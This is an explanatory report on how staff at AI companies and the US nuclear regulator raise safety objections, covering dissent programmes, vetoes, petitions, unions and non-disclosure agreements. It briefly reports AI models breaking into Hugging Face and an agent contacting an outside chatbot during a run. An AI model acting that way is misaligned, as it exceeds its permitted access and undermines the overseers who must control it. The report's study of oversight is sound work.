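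Pressure for speed has continued. Lutz and Cole (2025), in *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture*, reported on a workshop where former NRC officials called for faster decisions on DPOs, more ways to settle them early and less effort on minor issues. The workshop's sponsor, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, wants the NRC to license new reactors more efficiently. The former posts listed for participants and interviewees include five commissioners and four executive directors but only one engineer, so the proposals probably reflect senior officials' views better than those of employees who file DPOs.

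Evidence on how people fared after objecting is mixed. In 2014 the NRC surveyed the 12 DPO submitters who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said that management had heard their views, seven said the process had improved the final decision and six had received awards. The survey excluded anyone who had left, perhaps unhappily. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) gave much worse results for formal objectors. About three quarters reported poor performance reviews afterwards, and only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. These respondents had apparently filed non-concurrences, which might explain part of the difference.

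The NRC's own study of reprisals, released with its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), reports that the agency's inspector general had confirmed that several employees received lower ratings right after a non-concurrence, but could not establish that the objection was the reason. In a 2015 survey, about 62% of staff were willing to use one of the two programmes and about 15% were not, and 82% of the unwilling group gave fear of negative consequences as the reason. The small number of DPOs is therefore weak evidence that staff had little to object to.

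### A test cut short a week before launch

Suppose an evaluator at an AI company is testing whether a new model can break into well-protected computers. The plan calls for 400 attempts. A week before launch, her manager ends the test after 150 attempts, all of which failed, because another team needs the computers. She thinks this is a mistake.

By a common statistical shortcut, if *n* independent attempts all fail, one can be about 95% confident that the true success rate is below 3/*n*. With 150 failed attempts the limit is 2%, while 400 would have lowered it to 0.75%. The model may still be safe, but the company has less evidence of that than it had planned to collect.

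With written dissent, she adds half a page to the release memo, giving both numbers and explaining that two more days would complete the testing. The chief executive must read this and reply before approving the release. Dissent might well be enough here, because the remedy takes only two days and the missing attempts are hard to deny. But the chief executive could also reply that 2% is acceptable and launch on time.

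Required sign-off helps her more, provided she is the one who signs. She cannot truthfully certify that the team completed the planned test, so the launch waits until someone finishes it or corrects the memo. If the company changes the statement to "150 of 400 planned attempts", she can sign it and the launch can go ahead. The memo is then accurate, but the model is no safer. If her manager signs instead, the memo may remain inaccurate.

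OpenAI's 30-minute rule would not help her, because no alarm has gone off and the model has done nothing suspicious. A broader stop-work rule might let her pause the launch for, say, three working days while someone outside her team looks at the test. That would be enough time to run the remaining attempts, which would settle the matter better than arguing about them.

An evaluator could also appeal to a committee of the board. The committee would need a member available the week of the appeal, enough technical help to understand the dispute, and the power to hold the launch until it decides. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has requested delays before, but that does not give an evaluator the right to appeal to it.

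The NRC's DPO programme would be far too slow for her. It doesn't apply until the company has made its decision, and the target for screening alone is ten business days, twice as long as she has. A first decision on the usual timetable would take 27 weeks, by which time the company might have replaced the model. Non-concurrence would suit her better, as long as her manager couldn't treat the launch date as a compelling reason to sign first.

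### The case for a staff veto

Supporters of a veto can argue that staff know more about a model's dangers than executives do, have fewer conflicts of interest and would use a veto sparingly. If all this is true, giving staff a veto should prevent some bad releases and do little harm.

The claim about knowledge is largely right for the tests that employees run themselves, but weaker for the overall risk, since few employees see every team's results and safeguards. But knowledge alone doesn't justify a veto, because written advice would be enough if executives acted on it sensibly. The argument for a veto therefore depends on executives ignoring sound warnings, perhaps because of money or competition.

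Conflicts of interest are harder to compare. Executives face pressure from investors and want their products to succeed, but many employees also hold equity that could gain value from a successful launch. Some have spent a year building the model and want people to use it. A safety researcher may have less to gain from the launch, but might overestimate a danger they have made a career of studying. Staff don't all want caution, either. OpenAI's employees made their greatest show of collective power to bring back their chief executive, and the NRC employee in the Cooper case thought the agency was being too strict. A general staff veto could block a safety measure as easily as a release, so it matters a great deal which staff hold the veto and which decisions it covers.

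The 28 differing professional opinions (DPOs) at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in about ten years may suggest that staff would use a veto sparingly, but a DPO takes a lot of work, may harm a career and cannot stop anything. The NRC's figures can't show whether people would use a real veto more readily because it works, or less readily because colleagues would blame them for the delay.

The number of people who hold the veto also matters. Suppose 100 evaluators can each block a release alone, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe one. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one blocks it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If blocking requires at least three objections, the chance falls to about 8%. The true figures would differ because colleagues talk to one another and share mistakes, but the calculation still shows why a veto for every worried individual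 would stop many harmless releases, even if each person were careful. However, requiring three objectors could let an unsafe release through when only one person has seen the problem.

A mistaken veto might delay a useful product by some weeks, while a mistaken release could cause irreversible damage, especially if the company publishes the model's weights, the files that allow anyone to run it. This difference is a reason for caution when the possible harm is severe, but a much weaker one for an ordinary product update. Delay can also cause harm if the model would help people find and repair security flaws.

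Accountability is a more serious objection. A board can dismiss a chief executive who makes a reckless decision, but it is less clear who should judge an evaluator who blocks a release for a bad reason. If the chief executive can dismiss the evaluator, the veto is not independent, but if nobody can, the evaluator answers to no one. Written reasons and review by the board would help with both problems, but the board would then have the final say and the evaluator's veto would be only temporary.

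Executives can also object that competitors will not wait. If the most careful company stops for two months, a less careful one may release a similar model first, and the public may be no safer. This objection is strongest against long delays over dangers that rival models already pose, and weaker against a three-day hold to finish a test. It applies equally to a delay that the chief executive orders. Taken too far, it also undermines all the companies' standards. Stelling and colleagues note that several companies measure their risks relative to those of competitors, which could let all of them become less strict together.

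The argument supports a short hold better than a permanent veto. A few named evaluators could stop a release for several days by giving written reasons, and the hold would lapse unless a board committee renewed it. This would have given the evaluator with the unfinished test enough time. It would not help someone who objected to the company's whole direction, since more time would not resolve that objection.

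### Did staff bring about the pauses of 2026?

OpenAI paused work in August 2026 and again in September, and Anthropic announced a training delay that November. Each could be an example of employee voice working, but only if employees urged a decision-maker to stop and this affected the decision. Running a test or responding to an alarm may also lead to a pause, but it is not quite the same as urging one.

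Employees presumably did much of the work behind the finding about Astra that contributed to OpenAI's August pause, but the company's account does not identify who proposed the pause or whether executives resisted it. After July's protest letter, executives knew that many staff were worried, but the fact that the pause came later doesn't show that the letter changed their minds.

In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, credited OpenAI with a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models and linked the pause to how its researchers might otherwise have reacted. This is an outsider's opinion about the company's motives. If he is right, the researchers had influence without using any formal procedure, because executives anticipated their reaction. Such influence leaves few records, and it could disappear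 if executives became less afraid of losing staff.

The September case provides better evidence of what staff did. Within minutes of the alarm, a person was investigating the agent that had contacted an outside chatbot, but the agent's run continued for more than two hours. If the rule OpenAI announced in August covered this alarm, the teams missed its deadline by more than an hour. Employees were slow to use their power to stop the run, or perhaps unsure that they could. Accounts of the wider halt that followed do not establish whether the investigators asked for it or executives ordered it on their own initiative.

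On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest phase of a model's training. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The announcement came less than a week after Mills's article and partly met the wishes of the most worried insiders, but executives could have reached a similar view on their own. A dated request from staff and a written reply would help to show whether employees influenced the decision, and Anthropic could publish such documents without naming the employees.

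## Petitions, unions and seats on the board

*Collective voice* means that employees make a demand together, through a petition, a union or an elected representative. It shows managers that many people share a view, which separate conversations may not. It also reduces the risk to each employee, because a company that could sideline one person would find it hard to punish 500. Employees can also threaten to strike or leave together, which would harm the company because executives can usually replace one unhappy researcher but would struggle to replace several hundred.

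The number of signatures on a petition is an imperfect measure of opinion, though. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained why with a model in which each person joins a protest once enough others have. Suppose that among 100 engineers, one would sign a petition alone, another would sign after seeing one signature, a third after seeing two, and so on. All 100 sign. But if the second engineer needs to see two signatures instead of one, only the first engineer signs, although opinion has hardly changed. The same process can exaggerate support, because the last people to sign may do so mainly to avoid standing out.

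Petitions also suit some concerns better than others. The evaluator whose test ended after 150 attempts could not easily start one, because few of her colleagues know about the test and she has only a week. A military contract is much easier to organise against, because everyone can understand it and read about it in the news.

### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google had a small contract to work on it, reportedly worth at least $9 million. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a petition against the contract, according to The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract*. They asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. Several also resigned. That June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract, and then published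 principles that ruled out AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

The signatories were only about 5% of the roughly 85,000 employees of Alphabet, Google's parent company. They probably succeeded because the company had little to lose by giving way and much more to lose in a long public quarrel with engineers. In *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a Google DeepMind researcher said this kind of leverage had never been very direct and worked by making controversial projects too costly to continue.

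The protesters won a promise but no say over later changes to it. In February 2025 Google removed the commitment on weapons and surveillance from its public website.

### How OpenAI's staff defeated its board

The OpenAI letter of November 2023 was far more successful, measured by signatures and speed. Nearly all employees signed it, Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

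OpenAI's nonprofit board was meant to check management. It had the power to dismiss the chief executive so that it could put OpenAI's mission ahead of investors' profits. The directors said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave staff few details, so employees had to decide whether to support a leader they knew without being able to assess the accusation against him.

They also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of employee shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that people inside OpenAI had been told the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned immediately. Some employees may have signed because they believed this, and others because nearly everyone around them had already signed.

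People disagree about whether this was a defeat for safety. WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust and not from concerns about product safety. Two months later, Toner and Tasha McCauley, another departed director, wrote in The Economist that self-governance could not reliably withstand pressure from profit incentives.

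Even if the directors were wrong about Altman, any later board considering dismissing a popular chief executive will know that staff might reverse the decision. Collective voice strengthens whatever most employees want, so it can help executives avoid restraint as easily as it can impose it. A safety committee therefore needs some power that does not depend on staff support.

### Military AI in 2026

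In 2026 staff tried to organise across companies. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes how staff at the two rivals responded with a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", calling for resistance to military pressure to loosen limits on AI. A joint letter makes sense here because one company's refusal achieves little if another takes the contract.

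OpenAI still reached an agreement with the Pentagon. Google did too in late April, allowing the military to use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". More than 600 Google employees signed an open letter against the deal. That is about 0.3% of Alphabet's current workforce of roughly 190,000, far below the share that opposed Project Maven.

Some employees had also tried to persuade Google's leaders individually. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner recounts taking the matter to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and proposing a framework that was never evaluated. Turner says senior managers had insisted that Google would not give in. Dean publicly sided with Anthropic by signing a legal brief in its support, but this did not stop the deal.

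Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs, cost-cutting and spending on AI had weakened their bargaining power since 2018. The contract may also have mattered more to Google this time. Several competitors had accepted similar terms, and the government had just shown what it might do to a company that refused.

#### The union at Google DeepMind

In May 2026, employees at DeepMind's London office began a bid for what would be the first union at a frontier AI company. They wanted Google to stop the US Defense Department and the Israeli military from using its AI, and to restore the promise it had dropped in 2025. They also asked for an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds.

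Nolan explains that the 98% vote to unionise at DeepMind in the UK covered only staff who already belonged to the Communication Workers Union (CWU), and that there had been no vote of all employees. The Next Web reported it as a vote of DeepMind's UK workers. The result shows that the union's members were united, but not that most of the office agreed with them.

Google refused to recognise the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and its partner, Unite, voluntarily, but offered talks through Acas, a public mediation service. The CWU welcomed the offer in *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). A DeepMind spokesperson, quoted in Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026), said the unions had asked to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday", though the organisers gave none of these as their reason for starting the campaign.

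British law gives a union that meets certain conditions the right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. An employer may agree to discuss more, but this right does not oblige Google to negotiate over who uses Gemini. According to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), management now argues that employees can bargain only over holiday pay and hours, not over which contracts and technologies they work on. The right to refuse certain work may be the organisers' most promising demand, because it is at least partly about an employee's own duties.

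That right would protect the person who used it, but it wouldn't stop the project, because Google could give the work to someone else. It would give staff leverage only if many people with scarce skills refused at once. The CWU has raised the possibility of "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini.

As of 1 December, a ballot of about 1,200 London staff was expected soon. The union needs a majority of the votes cast, though organisers hope that over half the office will take part. They told Steinhorn that DeepMind worries about losing researchers and has been reluctant to push hard against them. All of Steinhorn's interviewees supported the union. One was Sofia Liguori, an engineer who resigned over military contracts, as Biddle (2026) reported in October in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. The interviewees were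 more optimistic about their strength than the people Nolan heard from in spring, but they could be right about this office, where the skills are unusually scarce.

Organising has at least become easier. In November, after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces, Google agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices (Stan 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

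| Case | Main demand | Known support | Leverage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | End a drone contract | About 4,000 people, or 5% of staff | Resignations and bad publicity | Contract not renewed; Google dropped its wider promise in 2025 |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Replace the board and restore Altman | Over 700 of about 770 staff | Job offers from Microsoft | Altman back within five days |
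| Google's Pentagon deal, 2026 | Reject the deal | Over 600 people, or 0.3% of staff | Mostly publicity | Google signed |
| DeepMind union, 2026 | Limits on military use and a right to refuse work | 98% of CWU members who voted | Possible strikes | Recognition refused; ballot expected |

The cases are too few and too different to show which factor mattered most. Support was highest where staff won outright, but those employees also had other jobs waiting and their chief executive wanted what they were demanding.

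### Pacing the Frontier

The largest joint statement by AI company staff, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared on 28 July, about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They argued that society might need to gain time, but that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

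A group of 1,134 AI staff asked the US government to back international work on technical and political tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for an immediate pause, as Stan (2026) emphasised in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. They also did not name a model that a company should hold back or a level of danger at which development should slow.

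The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the public list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The petition's website later showed 1,171 names, and the total had passed 1,300 by September. According to a later letter, 394 of the signatories were from OpenAI. That is fewer than signed the 2023 letter supporting Altman, although OpenAI had since grown several times larger.

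Of the first 1,134 signatories, 267 were anonymous, which is surprising for a statement that two of the main employers endorsed. The list doesn't include their reasons. Some may still have feared consequences at work, while others may have wanted to avoid online harassment or valued their privacy.

#### The executives who signed

The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its co-founders. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed, as did Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, and the chief scientist of Meta's AI division, Shengjia Zhao.

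Anthropic said that it supported the petition and that its own research pointed to the need for such tools, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, according to a CNN report carried in ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Altman went further the next day, telling reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language and that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

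Meta declined to comment to CNN, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, took the opposite side in The Wall Street Journal. Semafor quotes him as arguing that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, should not be "restricted to a few institutions". He was also surprised that public discussion of AI was "so filled with doom". His concern about concentrated power is serious, since under any system for slowing development, someone would have to decide who may continue.

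Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the petition himself. The signatories were addressing the US government, and their employers agreed with them on the main question. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the petition was therefore closer to joint lobbying by staff and management than to employees challenging a decision.

Zhao and his colleagues at Meta came closer to exercising employee voice, because they were publicly supporting something their chief executive opposed. But there were few of them, whereas in May more than 1,000 people at Meta had signed a petition against a programme that collected data on employees to train AI, according to Common Dreams. The two groups are not directly comparable, since most Meta employees don't work on frontier models. Still, it may be easier to organise people around what a company does to them than around a risk to everyone.

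The petition could arguably count as employee voice at all the companies. If researchers had the idea and persuaded their executives, the executives' signatures are a sign of success. OpenAI's part in the wording makes this hard to judge, because the company could have made a radical draft harmless or only tidied a text that staff had already agreed on. Dated early drafts would help settle the question.

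Some employees also used the petition to say more than their employers had. Leo Gao of OpenAI described the world as "locked in a deadly race" and called for coordination to slow down. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment there, worried that efforts to reduce the risks might not keep up with development. These comments were personal, and The Decoder noted that the signatories did not agree with one another. A broad request attracts more signatures, but it lets executives decide what it means for their next model.

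#### After the petition

John Schulman, now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the petition partly because it would create "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. That shared knowledge may be the petition's most useful effect inside the companies. An engineer at Anthropic who wants to delay a training run can now cite the chief executive's signature, and knows that hundreds of colleagues have signed too.

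Schulman also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government became involved. Companies then mostly acted separately. OpenAI paused some of its training in August, and in November Amodei announced Anthropic's delay in an essay whose title repeated the petition's phrase about pacing the frontier. Both steps show that a company can slow down briefly on its own despite the competition the signatories described, but neither is the international effort they requested.

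It is hard to credit the petition with either step, because executives at both companies already supported its aims. Their support also doesn't show how safe it is for an individual to keep pressing the point. The later dismissal of Jasmine Wang, who had supported the petition, raises that question.

### Works councils

A petition ends once managers reply to it or ignore it. Formal representation lasts longer, because elected employees have continuing rights to receive information and take part in decisions. Germany has two well-developed forms, works councils and employee seats on company boards.

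Employees can elect a works council at any German workplace with at least five permanent staff. Management needs the council's agreement on certain matters, including working hours and introducing technology that can monitor employees. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. Since 2021, a council that has to assess the use of AI at work can call in an expert at the employer's expense.

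The council's rights over products are much weaker. In companies with more than 100 employees, management must discuss production plans and finances with a committee that the council appoints, but does not need the committee's consent. A works council might have blocked a programme like Meta's collection of employee data, but it could only ask questions about the release of a dangerous model. An AI company could voluntarily give a council more power, for example by requiring its consent to any change in the safety framework. Google's employees had no such power when the company withdrew its promise on weapons.

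### Board seats

Large German companies have a supervisory board that appoints and oversees the managers. Employees elect a third of its members in companies with more than 500 staff, and half in companies with more than 2,000. In the larger companies, shareholders normally choose the chair, who can break a tie. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff might regain leverage through a seat in the company's ethics or deployment reviews, or even on Alphabet's board.

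The effects of such seats are hard to measure because companies that have them differ from other companies in size and age. In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining used a change in German law to address this problem. Stock corporations formed before 10 August 1994 generally had to keep giving workers a third of the seats, however small they were. Those formed later were exempt if they had fewer than 500 employees. The economists compared companies formed just before and just after that date, which should otherwise have been similar. As a check, they looked for the same difference among limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed.

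The study found that companies with worker directors built up more capital than comparable firms, did not pay higher wages, and outsourced less work. It found no clear effect on profits. These results contradict critics of worker directors, who often predict that they will push up wages and so discourage owners from investing.

A second test comes from Finland, where from 1991 employees of companies with at least 150 staff could claim representation on the board or another management body, usually with about one seat for every four other members. In *Voice at Work* (2021), Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer compared these companies with smaller ones before and after the law took effect. If Hirschman was right that voice is an alternative to exit, fewer people should have resigned once they had representatives. The researchers found no effect on voluntary departures, and at most small improvements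 in wages, job security, health and other measures of job quality. Company survival, productivity and capital per worker rose slightly. A 2008 law that extended shop-floor representation had similarly limited effects.

Interviews and surveys in the Finnish study suggested that representatives mainly helped information to flow and did not give workers much more power. This is mildly encouraging for safety decisions, because a director elected by staff could tell the board about a shortened test or a divided research team without going through the chief executive. The results also weaken the argument that giving employees a minority of seats would damage an AI company as a business.

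Neither study measured whether worker directors prevented dangerous products, delayed launches or exposed misconduct. Both report average effects across many ordinary companies, and an average could easily miss one important decision. Worker directors who hold a minority of seats can also lose every vote, so their role is advisory unless the company's rules give them a separate power to delay a release.

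Giving employees half the seats on a board may not be enough to prevent misconduct. Employee representatives held half the seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board while the company sold diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. The case doesn't show that the representatives knew about the cheating, or that a board without them would have done better. But representatives can only question what reaches the board, and they may care most about protecting jobs.

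At an AI company, who votes would also matter. If OpenAI's whole staff had elected a third of its directors in 2023, those directors would probably have opposed Altman's removal, as more than 90% of the staff did. A director elected only by the people who test models might bring more independent information about safety, though other employees could reasonably ask why a small group should represent them. Any such director would need to see the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation before a launch, and be free to speak to the evaluators without a manager present.

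## Secrecy agreements and the right to warn

An employee who takes a concern outside the company has usually promised to keep some of the details secret. Four kinds of restriction can apply: trade-secret law, non-disclosure agreements, non-disparagement agreements, and contract terms that put the employee's equity at risk. These forbid different things, though people often call them all "NDAs".

### What each restriction covers

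A *trade secret* is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A method for training a model could qualify. Anyone who wrongly discloses a trade secret can face a lawsuit or criminal charges, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the legal research group LawAI. Trade secret law gives companies a reason to invest in research, since a rival could otherwise get the results by hiring away one engineer. A 2016 federal law lets people reveal trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law.

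A *non-disclosure agreement* is a contract and usually covers much more. William Saunders, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, notes in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that companies can define "confidential information" as anything that isn't public, including internal discussions. Companies have good reasons to keep some information private, such as customers' data, security plans and frank talk among executives. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* describes an extreme case, in which federal prosecutors alleged that a former employee had hidden a recording device in the room.

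A *non-disparagement agreement* forbids criticism, even criticism based on public facts. If the agreement is mutual, it binds both sides. It can be useful when an employer and an employee settle a dispute and neither wants it to continue in public. The case for it is much weaker when a company asks everyone who leaves to sign one.

Equity terms can make speaking out very expensive, even though they do not themselves forbid it. A company might threaten to cancel *vested* equity, which an employee has already earned, or to exclude the employee from *tender offers*, the occasional sales in which staff of a private company can turn shares into cash. An employer may reasonably offer extra money to someone who agrees to drop legal claims, but threatening to take away pay that the person has already earned is harder to defend.

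Three remarks by an imaginary former engineer show how the restrictions differ, assuming broadly written contracts and no legal exception:

| Remark | Trade-secret law | Non-disclosure agreement | Non-disparagement agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The published test results show that this release was reckless." | Allows it | Allows it | Forbids it |
| "The head of safety wanted two more weeks of tests, and the chief executive refused." | Usually allows it | Forbids it | Probably forbids it |
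| "This is how the company trained the model." | Forbids it | Forbids it | Allows it, unless it is a criticism |

### OpenAI's exit papers

For years, OpenAI combined several of these restrictions in the papers it gave to departing employees. Employees had 60 days to sign a general release or lose their vested equity. The release came with a lifelong ban on criticising the company, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a violation, according to an investigation by the news site Vox, quoted in Futurism. In two cases that Vox examined, the papers expired after seven days. Everyone who signed also had to keep the terms secret, so new recruits could not learn about them from people who had left.

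Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, and on 11 May 2024, the month after he resigned, he confirmed on the online forum LessWrong that he had given up equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued it at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. He wrote that he wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI, although he wasn't sure yet what he would say. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining, so he could give his opinions but not reveal confidential information.

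Vox published its investigation on 17 May. Its reporter, Kelsey Piper, later said that OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. On 18 May, Sam Altman wrote on X that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it.

Vox then published documents that made this harder to believe, including incorporation papers Altman had signed in April 2023 that gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel former employees' equity. Vox also found that when one person refused the first agreement and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead said he would be unable to sell it.

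Altman's signature shows that he approved the papers, but not that he read every clause, and how much he knew remains in dispute. In April 2025 a former OpenAI researcher, Todor Markov, accused him in a court declaration of having "directly lied to employees" about it, Fortune (2025) reported. Markov had seen the company from inside, but by then he worked for its rival Anthropic, and the declaration was part of a filing in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

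On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It also dropped non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and released former staff from existing ones, except where the promise was mutual, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed such agreements, and found five who had publicly confirmed their release. Others may also have been released, since most people had little reason to announce it.

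The company was less clear about share sales. In July five US senators asked whether it would give up other ways of penalising critics, such as shutting them out of tender offers. OpenAI did not answer that question in its reply, though it promised not to enforce non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual, as NDTV reported, and repeated that it had never cancelled vested equity. A spokesperson had told Vox in May that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". That should reassure those who join a competitor, but the spokesperson did not directly address those who criticise OpenAI.

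OpenAI backed down within a week of the first Vox report, before any regulator or court had ruled on the agreements. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) credit the media coverage and say the law gave Kokotajlo little protection. His refusal to sign was also essential, since reporters could hardly have asked about his equity otherwise.

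### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, has a rule that forbids companies to hinder anyone from reporting a possible violation of securities law to it. In mid-2024, one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements hindered such reports.

Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn (2024), in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn Attorney for Confidential AI Whistleblower*, explains that his firm first filed a formal complaint and then, on 1 July, wrote to the SEC's chair to press for an immediate investigation. The Washington Post made the letter public on 13 July. The firm listed four alleged violations in KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024):

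- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements confidential, even though the terms themselves broke securities law.
- Employees had to give up the financial rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

The whistleblowers asked the SEC to inspect all of OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements, fine the company for each improper one, and make it tell current and former staff about their right to report. On 1 August Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked Altman how often since 2023 employees had asked for permission to give federal authorities information, and whether OpenAI had granted it. The answer would help show how much the consent requirement mattered in practice, though the figures would leave out employees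 who were afraid to ask.

AIWI found no public record of any SEC action on the complaint, so the allegations remain unproven. The SEC does still enforce the rule. In May 2026 it fined the retailer Foot Locker $148,000 over separation agreements that made former staff give up whistleblower rewards, according to MoFo's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026). The fine came to $1,000 for each of the 148 people who had signed, well below many earlier penalties. At that rate, OpenAI would pay $500,000 for 500 agreements, perhaps a quarter of what Kokotajlo alone stood to lose.

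Even a complete victory would have helped only with reports to the SEC about securities law, and would not have let an engineer tell a journalist about an unsafe model. Under OpenAI's current policy on raising concerns, staff may report to government agencies, including the SEC.

### Changes at Anthropic and other companies

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong that the company had routinely included them in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity, had been removing them since 1 June, and would not enforce the old ones.

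Neel Nanda, who left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months, confirmed that he had signed such an agreement in return for cash and had been unable to reveal it. He had no equity to lose and could have refused the money, but wrote that he had undervalued his freedom to speak. Anthropic released him when he asked. McCandlish expressed regret that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention them, but others on the forum replied that the agreements they knew of had explicitly forbidden it.

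Anthropic's terms were much less coercive than OpenAI's, because the people who signed were offered new money. But in both cases, secrecy kept outsiders from knowing whether former employees who stayed silent were satisfied or had signed away their right to criticize the company.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. AIWI reports that in the January 2026 index, Anthropic scored 10 out of 10 for making clear that its agreements can't block safety-related whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google scored 7, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies scored zero because they had published no such assurance. Employees at the companies that scored zero have less to rely on if they want to speak, though the score doesn't prove that those companies silence anyone.

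### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's reversal, 11 current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published a letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented the group for free. The leading AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

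The signatories began by writing that AI could do harm ranging from deeper inequality to human extinction, and that the companies had acknowledged this. Someone who doubts that AI could cause extinction can still accept this premise, since lesser disasters would also be worth a warning.

They next argued that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would not overcome those incentives. OpenAI's nonprofit board was one such structure, and its failed attempt to remove Altman the previous November supports the second claim.

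The signatories also pointed out that companies know far more than outsiders about their models and safeguards, and had only weak duties to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public. This is less true now, because California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and companies have let in some outside evaluators. But their access can be brief. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate for six days after its models broke into Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026).

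The signatories added that, without effective government oversight, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold these companies to account. But they said confidentiality agreements stop employees from raising concerns with anyone except the company, and ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts, while many of the risks come from legal ones.

If these premises are right, staff need someone outside the company whom they can tell. It doesn't follow that they should be able to tell everyone. A regulator with enough expertise and power would meet most of the need, and the signatories partly accepted this in the four principles they asked companies to adopt. Saunders, who signed the letter, later explained what kind of information each one was meant to cover:

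| Principle | Information | Who may hear it |
|---|---|---|
| No ban on risk-related criticism, and no threat to vested equity | Public facts and personal opinions | Anyone |
| An anonymous reporting process | Confidential information related to the concern | The board, regulators and an independent expert organisation |
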